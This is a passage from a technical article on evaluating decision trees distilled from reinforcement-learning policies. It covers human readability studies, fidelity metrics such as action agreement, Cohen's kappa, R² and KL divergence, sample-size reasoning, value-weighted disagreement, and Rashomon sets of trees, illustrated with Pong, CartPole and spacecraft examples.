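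People seem to find trees easier to follow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants worked through models by hand and did better with decision trees than with logistic regression or neural networks. They consistently failed with the largest networks, which suggests a limit of around 100 operations. However, the researchers didn't test other models with that many operations, so the difficulty may be specific to networks. A path of 15 or 18 tests is well below this limit. For people who want to understand the whole policy, the number of leaves will probably become a problem long before the depth does.

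### Measuring readability without readers

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, Kohler and colleagues propose two substitute measures. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

Both measures depend on how the program is written, because a single line can call a software library that performs thousands of operations. The researchers therefore "unfold" all the policies into plain Python, writing out each formula and test, and run them on the same type of processor. Before unfolding, policies of the same type scored almost the same regardless of size.

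One study distilled existing networks into about 40,000 policies for 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots, and four Atari games described by lists of objects instead of pixels. The policies were linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees whose tests combine several features, and small neural networks. Trees did better than neural networks on the time measure, but on program size, a neural network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

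Simpler policies didn't always get less reward. Kohler and colleagues could simplify policies for the simulated spacecraft up to a point without losing reward, and in Pong only policies below a certain complexity solved the game. The best compromise between simplicity and reward was a small neural network for the spacecraft and a tree for Pong, so no type of policy was best everywhere. The number of features in the state was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 features. All these comparisons use return, not agreement with the original network.

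They also timed a program that verifies policies, for example by checking whether a lander close to the ground could ever thrust downwards. Verification was faster for policies that scored as simpler, across 500 random questions for each of four simulated robots. However, they timed only linear formulas and small neural networks, because trees need different software whose times wouldn't be comparable, so the result doesn't show that small trees are quicker to verify than large ones.

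The two measures are useful for comparing thousands of policies, but they don't show whether the features are meaningful. Renaming "angle" as "F13" would make a program two bytes shorter and much harder to understand. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* acknowledges that counting leaves has a similar weakness, since people may find a larger tree with clear features more readable than a smaller one without them.

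### The human study in ReShap

Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants one decision tree and four states from Ms. Pac-Man, and asked them to work out the tree's action in each state. They recorded the answers and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's action. It can therefore show whether people can follow a series of threshold tests, and how long they take, but not whether they understand the network, whose actions weren't used in scoring. A participant who followed the tree perfectly would have received full marks even if the tree's action had differed from the network's in all four states.

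A reader's accuracy in following a tree sets limits on their accuracy in predicting the network, if both are measured on the same states. Suppose a reader gives the tree's action in 90% of states, and the tree matches the network in 95%. The reader then predicts the network correctly in at least 85% of states, because the reader's errors and the tree's errors together affect at most 15%. This calculation requires the agreement figure for the tree that people read, but the scores in *ReShap* are for fuller trees than the printed ones.

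The tree's inputs were the unlabelled outputs of an image encoder, so a participant could apply every test without knowing whether it related to a ghost, a wall or a pellet. The participants may also have worked from a different tree than the one printed. For each question, Qian and colleagues list the values of features 2, 4 and 12, such as 15,111.683 for feature 12, but the printed tree they refer to first tests feature 13, which nobody could do using only the listed values.

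We can't tell from the response times and trust ratings whether this tree made people faster or more trusting, because every participant used the same kind of model. A comparison would need a second group that read a larger tree, a formula or no explanation. A high rating also doesn't show that an explanation helps. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 participants predicted an agent's decisions more accurately from a tree than from text, but they rated one version of the text as more useful.

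*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an earlier study that compared three kinds of model. Participants used a tree, a list of rules or a simple network to predict actions in five CartPole states. Each model was itself the policy, so anyone who followed it correctly also predicted the agent's action. A distilled tree only approximates the agent's policy, so a study has to test separately whether people can use the tree to predict the agent.

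### Predicting the original agent

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations drawn from a tree help people predict the actions of the agent the tree copies. Their 29 participants watched an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where a medic and an engineer move through 20 rooms to clear rubble and save victims. Participants predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation, and predicted again.

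For the main explanations, the researchers distilled a tree with DAgger, extracted the path through it for each state, and used a language model to turn that path into prose. Participants predicted the agent's behavior more accurately with this prose than with no explanation, a plain template listing the same tests, or a language model's account based on sampled states and actions. The effect sizes are matched to different comparisons in the paper's main text and appendix, so only the direction of the effects is safe to quote.

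Participants may have done better than with no explanation partly because they were answering the same question a second time. That can't explain the advantage over the template or the sampled states, because those predictions were second tries too. Participants did about as well with explanations written by a human expert, although a study this small could easily miss a difference. They also couldn't reliably spot false statements in the explanations, which is a risk when a language model writes them.

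This is evidence that a path can help people predict an agent, at least after a language model has put it into words. It doesn't show that people can learn a policy from a tree, since no participant saw the whole tree. A path may also be little help in predicting what comes next. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues had a language model predict the next action of an agent that was about to reach its immediate goal, so the path covered a decision that would soon be irrelevant. For agents that put rescue first, the model was right in 40% of cases when it used an explanation based on the path, and in 75% when it used one based on sampled states and actions.

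People have similar trouble inferring an agent's aims from explanations of single actions. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 participants tried to identify which of four goals an agent was pursuing, such as surviving or eating dots. They were right 28.7% of the time with one method that focused on the agent's next action and 22.5% with another, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Neither method produced a tree, but a single path through a tree also explains only one action.

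An analyst could look for the largest tree that readers can use by giving each group of readers a tree of a different size, say 8, 16 or 32 leaves, and giving another group no tree. Each group would then predict the network's actions in new states. If the 32-leaf group did no better than the 16-leaf group, the extra leaves would not be helping those readers, even if the larger tree agreed with the network more often.

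## Measuring how closely the tree matches the network

Researchers use "fidelity" for many different measurements of how well a tree agrees with its network. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected 362 publications that propose or use metrics for evaluating explanations. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups and found no standard procedure and no consensus on which metrics to use. For trees that copy networks, the most common metric is action fidelity, the share of states in a specified set for which the tree and the network choose the same action.

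### Action fidelity and the one-leaf tree

For a set of states *S*, action fidelity is

$$F=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbb{1}\{\text{tree}(s)=\text{network}(s)\}.$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ. Qian and colleagues take this formula from Li and colleagues.

A high score can be easy to get. Suppose a network leaves a spacecraft's engine off in 90% of states and fires it in the other 10%. A tree with a single leaf, "engine off", scores 90% without testing any feature. A tree that scores 95% still makes half as many errors as the one-leaf tree.

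Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

*p_e* is the agreement expected if the tree and the network each kept their overall action frequencies but chose independently. If the 95% tree also leaves the engine off in 90% of states, *p_e* is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is 0.13/0.18 = 0.72. For the one-leaf tree, *p_e* is 0.9 and kappa is 0.

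*Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?* (2023) compares rules for deciding which patients to treat, using kappa and a related measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient. With two actions, the measures are equal when the tree chooses each action as often as the network does, as is the case here. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, although the paper describes it as no agreement. The one-leaf tree, for example, has a kappa of 0 but matches the network in 90% of states.

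A table of both policies' choices is more informative than any single score. The figures for the 95% tree follow from its agreement and its action frequencies:

| | Tree: engine off | Tree: fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: engine off | 0.875 | 0.025 | 0.900 |
| Network: fire | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.100 |
| Total | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1.000 |

The tree fires the engine in 75% of the states where the network does, which is its recall for that action. Its precision is also 75%, meaning that the network fires in 75% of the states where the tree does. Recall for "engine off" is 97%. An engineer who wants to know why the network fires the engine needs the 75% figures, which can't be seen from the overall score of 95%. Averaging the recalls gives every action equal weight, however rare it is, and yields 86% for this tree and 50% for the one-leaf tree.

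The same two shares can describe a single rule. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) turn written explanations of a policy into rules and check them against the policy's recorded actions. For each rule, they consider what share of an action's occurrences the condition covers, and how often the policy takes that action when the condition holds. They also count the states that no rule covers. A tree has no such gaps, because every state, even one unlike anything in the training data, reaches a leaf.

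### Forces and probabilities

When actions are continuous, two policies almost never choose exactly the same action, so analysts measure the size of the difference. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) use the mean squared error between the network's actions and those of a surrogate made of rules with linear formulas. This error is in squared units of the action, so they rescale it by the range of outputs before comparing tasks.

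A mean squared error can be hard to judge, even in familiar units. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports an error of 0.40 for a tree copying a random forest that predicts students' grades, and 4.27 for a tree copying a neural network that does the same. These errors correspond to typical differences of about 0.6 and 2.1 grade points between the tree and the model it copies. Whether 2.1 points is a lot depends on how much the network's predictions vary from student to student.

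The coefficient of determination, *R*², takes that variation into account:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(s)-g(s))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(s))},$$

where *f* is the network's output and *g* is the surrogate's. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, uses it as the measure of fidelity for linear surrogates. A perfect copy scores 1, and a one-leaf tree that always outputs the network's average action scores 0, so *R*² has the baseline that action fidelity lacks. Suppose a tree's mean squared error is 0.01. If the network's forces have a variance of 1, *R*² is 0.99. If the network holds the pole almost still, with forces whose variance is also 0.01, *R*² is 0.

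*R*² is stricter than correlation. If the network's forces average zero and a surrogate always applies exactly half of each force, the correlation between them is 1, but *R*² is 0.75. *R*² is still an average over separate states, so it can miss how actions follow one another. Al-Tamari and Kadour found that their tree's forces and the network's followed each other closely on the same recorded states, but the tree's jerky control showed up when each policy balanced the pole by itself. They therefore also counted how often the force changed direction, which is a sensible addition wherever actions are continuous.

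The match rate can also mislead when a policy chooses its actions at random. Suppose a network pushes right with probability 0.7 and left with probability 0.3. A perfect copy that draws its own actions matches the network's draws only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A tree that always pushes right matches them 70% of the time, so it scores higher even though it is a worse copy. Comparing each policy's most likely action avoids this problem but ignores the probabilities.

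The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities themselves:

$$D(s)=\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,\log\frac{\pi(s,a)}{\hat\pi(s,a)},$$

where π is the network's probability for each action and π̂ is the tree's. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical. If the network has 0.51 for right and 0.49 for left, and the tree has them the other way round, the most likely actions differ but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the network has 0.99 and 0.01 and the tree has 0.51 and 0.49, the most likely actions match and the divergence is 0.62. It is infinite if the tree gives zero probability to an action the network sometimes takes, which is always the case when a tree with one fixed action per leaf copies a stochastic network. To use the measure, the analyst has to store action probabilities in the leaves and keep them all above zero.

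*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) compares a learned treatment policy with doctors' decisions by how often they agree, how much probability the policy gives to the doctor's action, and the divergence between their action probabilities. An analyst who has only a record of the network's actions can use the second measure for a tree with probabilities in its leaves, by calculating how much probability the tree gives to the network's action.

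### Whose states the score covers

All these measures are averages over states, so the score depends on which states are used, even when the tree and the network stay the same. Suppose a CartPole tree matches the network in 99.5% of states where the pole is nearly upright, but in only 40% of states where it leans badly. When the network controls the cart, the pole leans badly in 0.2% of the states visited, so the tree scores 99.4% on those states. When the tree controls the cart, its mistakes make the pole lean badly in 20% of the states visited, so its score on those states is 87.6%.

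Published scores cover different sets of states. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, define agreement over the states the network visits. Qian and colleagues average over a set *S*, and they had earlier used *S* for the set of all possible states. Taken literally, their formula would give every possible Atari screen equal weight, which they can't have intended.

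Some analysts deliberately collect other states. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues grouped the visited states into clusters and drew new states around the cluster centres with a little noise, so common situations count for little more than rare ones. Al-Tamari and Kadour added noise to the network's actions so that the pole came close to falling and the data included the network's recoveries. Both methods produce good training data, but a score on such states doesn't estimate how often the tree and the network agree in ordinary operation.

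If the tree is meant to explain the network, the main score should measure their agreement on states the network visits, in episodes held out from training. If the tree will replace the network, agreement on the states the tree visits matters more. Measuring this takes little extra work, since the analyst only has to run the network on those states, as DAgger does to label its data. Reporting both scores is best, because a large gap between them shows that the tree reaches states where it no longer matches the network.

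### How many states are enough

A tree that matches the network on every test state may still disagree with it on other states. If the true disagreement rate is *p* and the test states are independent, the chance of finding no disagreement in *n* states is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If 300 test states show no disagreement, the rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would require 30,000 independent states with no disagreement.

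If the tree and the network do disagree in some test states, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}}.$$

A score of 95% on 1,000 independent states has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%.

But states from the same episode aren't independent. The pole barely moves between one step and the next, so a tree that disagrees with the network at one step will often disagree at the next. If each episode has *m* states and ρ is the correlation between disagreements at two steps of the same episode, *n* states carry about as much information as

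$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 episodes of 500 steps and a correlation of 0.1, the 50,000 recorded states are worth only about 980. If the analyst found no disagreement in them, the limit would be about 0.3%, not the 0.006% that dividing 3 by 50,000 suggests.

If there are no disagreements, the analyst can't estimate the correlation but can count episodes instead. If none of 100 independent episodes contains a disagreement, then with 95% confidence at most about 3% of all episodes contain one, however the states within an episode are related. If there are disagreements, the analyst can compute a confidence interval by resampling whole episodes.

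The episodes need to differ from one another. If the game and the network are both deterministic and every episode starts in the same state, all the episodes will be identical. Each episode also needs to go entirely into either the training data or the test data. If analysts split individual states at random, almost every test state will have a nearly identical state in the training data, so a tree that has memorized its training data will score well.

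Some variation in fidelity scores comes from training, not from the choice of test states. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues trained three networks for each task and fitted three surrogates to each network. The nine results per task show how reliably the method works, but an engineer who has to explain one particular network needs many episodes from that network.

Agreement per step also makes a tree look closer to the network than agreement per episode does. At 99% agreement per step, an episode of 500 steps contains five disagreements on average. If the disagreements are independent, only 0.7% of episodes contain none, and the tree would have to match the network in 99.99% of states for 95% of episodes to contain none. If they come in clusters, 95% of episodes could contain none while the other 5% contain 100 each, which gives the same average. An engineer would treat these two trees very differently,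 so the share of episodes without any disagreement is also worth reporting.

### What a disagreement costs

Action fidelity counts every disagreement equally, even if some make no difference to the return and others end the episode. To weight each one by its cost, an analyst can use the network's value functions *V* and *Q*, as VIPER does. The value lost in state *s* is

$$\ell(s)=V(s)-Q(s,\text{tree}(s)).$$

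VIPER weights states by the loss from the worst possible action, whereas this formula uses the action that the tree actually chooses.

Comparing values over a whole task is practical only when the task is small. Dahlin and colleagues compared the value functions of their surrogates and networks where they could divide the state space into a manageable number of cells. For larger tasks, they used the share of matching actions instead.

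Two actions can also have similar values without being alike. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) studies 25 treatments for sepsis, each combining one of five doses of intravenous fluids with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The method groups actions whose estimated values are close. Many of the groups contain similar doses, but very high doses of both treatments sometimes count as nearly equivalent to giving neither. In those states, a tree that recommended neither treatment would lose almost no estimated value but would badly misrepresent a policy that prescribes very high doses of both.

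Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses add up exactly to the return that the tree gives up. Let *J* be minus the expected return, *T* the number of steps in an episode, and ℓ(tree) the average value lost per step over the tree's own visited states. Their Lemma 2.1 is

$$T\,\ell(\text{tree})=J(\text{tree})-J(\text{network}).$$

The proof adds up the losses along the tree's path. The loss at each step is the network's value before the step, minus the sum of the reward collected and the expected value after the step. When the losses are added, the value after each step cancels with the value before the next one. This leaves the network's value at the start minus the rewards the tree collects, which is the difference in return.

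So if no single disagreement can lose more than *u*, and the tree disagrees with the network in a fraction ε of the states it visits, the total loss over *T* steps is at most *uT*ε. With 500 steps, 1% disagreement and a maximum loss of 2 per disagreement, the tree loses at most 10. If one wrong action can lose the reward for the rest of the episode, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound is of little use. The lemma also requires the true values, but analysts usually have only the network's estimates.

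Theorem 2.3 in the same paper shows how badly counting disagreements can rank two policies. The proof uses a row of positions, and here the row runs from −9 to 9 with a limit of 30 steps. The agent starts at 0. Going down from position −8 earns 30, reaching position 9 earns slightly less, say 29.5, and every other position earns nothing. The episode ends after the agent collects a reward or leaves the row at either end. The best policy, which the surrogates are supposed to copy, goes left eight times and then down. One surrogate always goes left and the other always goes right:

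| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in its own 10 decisions | 1 | 9 |
| Matches in the best policy's 9 decisions | 8 | 0 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |
| Average value lost per step | 1 | 0.017 |

The surrogate that always goes left makes one mistake, at position −8, where it moves past the way down and loses all 30. The one that always goes right disagrees with the best policy at every position from 0 to 8. The first eight disagreements lose nothing, because there is still time to turn round and collect the 30. The ninth takes it to position 9 and loses 0.5. Dividing each total loss (30 and 0.5) by 30 steps gives the last row of the table.

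The theorem covers rows of any length. As the row and the time limit grow, the first surrogate's disagreement rate shrinks towards zero, but its average value lost stays at 1. The second surrogate's average value lost shrinks towards zero even though its disagreement rate stays high.

The surrogate that always goes left describes the original policy much better than the other surrogate does, since it correctly predicts eight moves out of nine and the other predicts none. Bastani and colleagues call it the worse policy, which is true for anyone who plans to use it. Lost value therefore shouldn't replace action fidelity when the purpose is explanation, but it is a useful second measure because it shows which disagreements matter for the task.

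### Return as a share of the network's

Many papers compare returns instead of individual decisions, dividing the surrogate's return by the network's. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use this ratio to measure performance, with a target of 1, and treat fidelity separately. They found that lower action error doesn't always bring a higher return, because small deviations build up and lead to different states. In one of their tasks, the agent balances two poles joined end to end, and slight differences in force can affect whether the poles stay up.

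The ratio is easy to interpret when returns are large and positive, but it becomes unstable when the network's return is near zero. If a tree earns 100 points less than its network, the ratio is 50% when the network's return is 200, but −900% when it is 10. When both returns are negative, a worse tree gets a higher ratio. If the network averages −100 and the tree −200, the ratio is 200%.

Subtracting a baseline return *G*₀, such as that of random play, from both gives a better scale:

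$$\frac{G_{\text{tree}}-G_0}{G_{\text{network}}-G_0}.$$

A surrogate no better than the baseline scores 0, and one as good as the network scores 1. This scale still fails if the network barely beats the baseline. The plain difference in points has none of these problems, and authors should report it alongside any percentage.

### Agreement and return in trained surrogates

Qian and colleagues compared three kinds of surrogate on the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner and on the simulated spacecraft. Besides decision trees, they used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and takes the action with the highest, and linear regression, which predicts the action's number and rounds it. The networks came from three training algorithms: DQN, and two called PPO and A2C, which produce networks that output action probabilities. The surrogates kept these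 shares of their networks' returns:

| Task and network | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Spacecraft, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| Spacecraft, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
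| Spacecraft, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |

The table leaves out the A2C networks for the two Atari games because each took the same action in every recorded state (action 8 in Ms. Pac-Man and action 4 in Road Runner). The distilled trees have one leaf each and agree with their networks in 100% of those states. Kappa is undefined here (0/0), which is appropriate because there is no variation in the actions for a tree to match. Qian and colleagues also call these cases uninformative. Averaging them in with the others would make a method look better than it is.

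The trees did well by this measure on the Atari games, but the game software reduced every reward to −1, 0 or 1 during training. If the reported returns use the same scale, a valuable fruit counts no more than a pellet, and two policies with the same return could have quite different scores in the ordinary game.

In the spacecraft results, the tree matched the DQN network's action in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the network's return. Logistic regression matched it less often, in 73.0% of states, but earned 198.4% of the network's return, more than four times as much as the tree. Logistic regression performed better than the network but was not a close copy of it, since it chose a different action in more than a quarter of states. The tree was only slightly closer. How good 78.0% is also depends on how often the network takes its most common action, because a one-leaf tree that always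 chose that action would match the network equally often.

The percentages probably exaggerate the differences in points. Linear regression scored −1,471.0% for the DQN network and −258.1% for the PPO network. If it earned about the same poor return in both cases, the DQN network's return was less than a fifth of the PPO network's, and logistic regression's 98.4% gain could be a modest number of points.

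Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense if the surrogate will fly the spacecraft, but fidelity should come first if the surrogate is meant to explain the network, since a return of 198.4% is evidence that the surrogate does something the network doesn't. They also write that trees and logistic regression recover most of the return across all three tasks, which is hard to reconcile with 45.6% for the tree and 44.9% for logistic regression in two of the spacecraft cases.

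In Qian and Zhao's earlier version of the method, too, closer agreement with the network did not always mean better performance. For the PPO network in Ms. Pac-Man, logistic regression agreed with the network in 82.9% of states but performed poorly. In Road Runner, a tree matched the DQN network in only 54.7% of states but slightly outperformed it. Qian and Zhao conclude that fidelity measures how well a surrogate matches the policy, not how well it does the task.

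An even sharper case comes from Liu and colleagues, who copied networks that play small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their method, FIPE, adds a penalty for departing from the network's action probabilities to the reward that guides the fitting. In a battle where the agent controls eight marines, five surrogates had almost the same agreement but very different win rates:

| Surrogate | Agreement with the network | Share of battles won |
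|---|---|---|
| Tree, VIPER | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree, DAgger | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree, FIPE | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, FIPE | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine, FIPE | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The last two rows show other kinds of model fitted by the same method. The support vector machine won more than 100 times as often as the VIPER tree, although their agreement differed by only 0.4 percentage points. In a smaller battle with three marines, agreement and win rate were more closely related. The FIPE tree scored higher on both than the VIPER and DAgger trees. Higher agreement therefore sometimes comes with a higher win rate, but not always.

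Liu and colleagues also average agreement and rescaled reward into one overall score. This hides the most useful information in the table, because a surrogate with high agreement and low reward can get the same score as one with the reverse.

### Agreement without the network's advantage

A surrogate can match most of what a network does and still miss whatever makes the network better than a simple model. Eshbaugh shows this for networks that predict numbers, using data on medical insurance costs. He trained a neural network and a linear model to predict the costs, then fitted a second linear model to the network's predictions. The second model is the surrogate. Its *R*² against the network was 0.92, which most people would call high fidelity. The models' *R*² against the actual costs were:

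| Model | *R*² against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

The network explains 9% more of the variation in costs than the ordinary linear model. The surrogate fails to capture 8% of the variation in the network's output, which could erase nearly all of that advantage. The surrogate predicts costs even less accurately than the ordinary linear model because it was fitted to the network's predictions, including their errors, rather than to the costs.

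A second experiment used house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range and tested them on the top and bottom tenths as well. The surrogate's *R*² against the network was about 0.65 in both the middle and top groups. Its typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle group but 0.086 smaller in the top group, where the network had become much less accurate. In the bottom group, this *R*² fell to 0.289.

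These networks only predict numbers, but a policy's return can depend on a small part of its behaviour in the same way. Suppose a short hand-written rule chooses the same action as the network in 95% of states, and the network's extra return over the rule comes from the other 5%. A tree that reproduces the rule has an action fidelity of 95%, and a tree with a fidelity of 96% might match the network in only a fifth of the states where the network departs from the rule. An analyst who has such a rule should therefore report agreement on those states separately.

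## When the tree matches the actions but uses different features

A tree can agree with the network in nearly every visited state and still test a feature the network doesn't use. For example, the network in the stripped-down version of Pong moves up when the opponent's paddle is above the agent's paddle (E is yes), and it doesn't use whether the ball is above the agent's paddle (B).

### A tree that follows the ball

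Suppose an analyst's tree has a single test and moves up only if B is yes. The tree and the network choose different actions only when B and E differ, which happens in 1% of visited states, so the action fidelity is 99%. Correcting for chance hardly lowers the score. The network moves up half the time, so Cohen's kappa is (0.99 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.98. The tree's recall is also 99% for both actions.

In the state where both features are yes, the Shapley values for the probability of moving up are:

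| | Marginal values (B, E) | Conditional values (B, E) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0, 0.5 | 0.245, 0.255 |
| Tree | 0.5, 0 | 0.255, 0.245 |

The tree's marginal values are the reverse of the network's. When B is revealed, the tree's probability of moving up rises from 0.5 to 1, whether or not E is already known. Revealing E never changes it. The conditional values barely show this difference, because the tree's and the network's differ by only 0.01 for each feature. An analyst who computed marginal values from the tree, because that is faster than explaining the network, would wrongly report that the agent watches the ball.

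If E is set to "no" in all the same visited states and B is left unchanged, the network never moves up. The tree doesn't test E, so it still moves up in the half of the states where B is yes, and agreement falls from 99% to 50%. Reversing E in every state instead lowers agreement to 1%. Action fidelity can't detect that the two policies use different features, because it compares them only on states as they occurred and not on how they respond to the same changes (their attribution agreement).

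The tree still predicts the agent's actions very well in ordinary play. It fails in cases such as the opponent's paddle jamming at the bottom of the screen. The tree predicts that the agent would keep following the ball, but the network would never move the agent's paddle up again.

If B and E matched in every visited state, the tree would have perfect fidelity but still test the wrong feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation with perfect fidelity can misstate which features a model uses.

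### Would CART pick the right feature?

With plenty of clean data, CART would not build this tree. It would split on E, which fits the network perfectly and leaves a Gini impurity of 0, rather than on B, which leaves about 0.02.

CART can distinguish B from E only if the data contain states where they differ. In 100 independent visited states, the probability that they never differ is 0.99^100, or about 37%. When they never differ, the two columns are identical, both splits have an impurity of 0, and the software breaks the tie by column order or at random. If it breaks ties at random, about 18% of all 100-state datasets produce the tree that tests B. A test set of 100 further states has the same 37% chance of containing no state where B and E differ.

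A sample of about 300 independent states has a 95% chance of including at least one where B and E differ. But the opponent's paddle and the ball are likely to separate for several frames at a time, for example just after a bounce, so thousands of frames may contain only a few such occasions.

More data won't help if the tree's version of E is noisy. Suppose the network takes the screen as input, while the tree gets object positions from a program that reads the screen and gets E wrong in a random 2% of states. The recorded E then matches the network's action in 98% of states and B matches it in 99%, so CART splits on B however many states it is trained on. A larger tree that tests both features does no better. When B and the recorded E disagree, the cause is about twice as likely to be a misreading of E as a real difference between the features, so the best guess is still to follow B.

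Errors of this size are realistic. When Delfosse and colleagues simulated an imperfect object detector for their Atari agents, they gave it a 5% chance of missing an object and position errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. If the analyst leaves E out of the tree's inputs, CART can't choose it.

A preference for simple models can also favour the wrong variable. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, tried to recover the rules of Pong by fitting equations to the game's memory from one episode of about 8,000 steps, played by a person. In the real game, the opponent moves down if the ball is below its paddle. The fitted equation instead set the opponent's speed equal to the ball's vertical speed, which is simpler than the true rule and matches it in the vast majority of steps. They suggest changing the ball's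 speed and checking whether the opponent's movement changes directly with it. Their equations describe the game rather than an agent, but limiting a tree's size can likewise favour a simple rule that is almost right.

### Several good trees with different features

A tree can also test both features. One tree moves up only if B and E are both yes, and another moves up if at least one is. Each differs from the network in one of the four combinations, so both have a fidelity of 99.5%. The table compares them with the two single-test trees. Its Shapley values are marginal and apply to the state where both features are yes.

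| The tree moves up when | Action fidelity | Shapley values (B, E) | Agreement with E set to "no" | Agreement with E set to "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E is yes | 100% | 0, 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| B is yes | 99% | 0.5, 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Both are yes | 99.5% | 0.2525, 0.2525 | 100% | 50% |
| Either is yes | 99.5% | 0.2475, 0.2475 | 50% | 100% |

An analyst with 100 states has a 37% chance of getting data on which all four trees have perfect fidelity. The last two columns show that a single change to E may not separate them either. With E set to "no", neither the network nor the tree that requires both features ever moves up. They differ only when the analyst sets E to "yes".

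The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) describes the effect as many different models being accurate for the same data, and presents a way to find every small tree that is nearly as good as the best one. Researchers developed such methods for ordinary prediction problems, but an analyst can also apply them to distilled trees, which are fitted to a table of labeled examples with the network's actions as the labels.

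The set depends on how much worse than the best a tree may be. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists trees in order of their score, where lower is better, and can stop at

$$\text{score}\le(1+\varepsilon)\times\text{best score}.$$

Suppose the score is the share of disagreements plus 0.01 for each leaf. The tree that tests E has two leaves and no disagreements, so it scores 0.02, which is the best possible here. The tree that tests B also has two leaves but disagrees in 1% of cases, so it scores 0.03. With ε = 0.5 the limit is 0.03, so both trees are in the set. The trees that test both features need three leaves and score 0.035, so they enter when ε reaches 0.75. If the score counted only disagreements, the best score would be 0, and no value of ε would admit a tree with any disagreements.

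An analyst can then check how much a feature's importance varies across the set, as *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* also describes. In the example, the marginal Shapley values of E and B each range from 0 to 0.5. Trees with nearly the same fidelity can therefore rely on entirely different features, so one tree is not enough evidence to say which feature matters. A narrow range can also mislead. If E isn't among the tree's inputs, the range is narrow because every good tree tests B, but all of these trees are wrong about the network.

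Finding these sets takes a lot of time and memory even for small trees. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, reduce both by orders of magnitude with an approximate method that regularly recovers almost the whole set. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) avoids listing the trees by searching for the best-fitting ones under which a planned decision would miss its target. Someone analyzing a policy could similarly ask how good a tree can be if it never tests E.

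Refitting the tree without a feature shows roughly how much its fidelity depends on that feature. In the example, the best tree without E has a fidelity of 99%, the best without B has 100%, and the best without either has 50%. The tree needs one of the two, but either works almost equally well. Analysts who use VIPER can also compare the trees from different rounds, which they would otherwise discard. If the top test changes from round to round while the fidelity stays about the same, the feature at the top of the final tree may have been chosen largely by chance.

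These checks are also worth running outside games. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) write that explanation methods often struggle with certain characteristics of engineering problems, including highly correlated inputs.

### How a tree raised a suspicion about Pong

The example simplifies what Delfosse and colleagues found in the real game in 2024. They trained two kinds of agent. One was an ordinary deep network that received the last four frames of the screen. The other worked in stages:

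1. A program listed the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and colour.
2. Fixed formulas computed relations between them, such as distances and speeds.
3. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, chose an action from these numbers.
4. VIPER distilled this small network into a decision tree, and the tree played the game.

The tree was therefore a copy of the small object-based network, not of the network that saw the screen.

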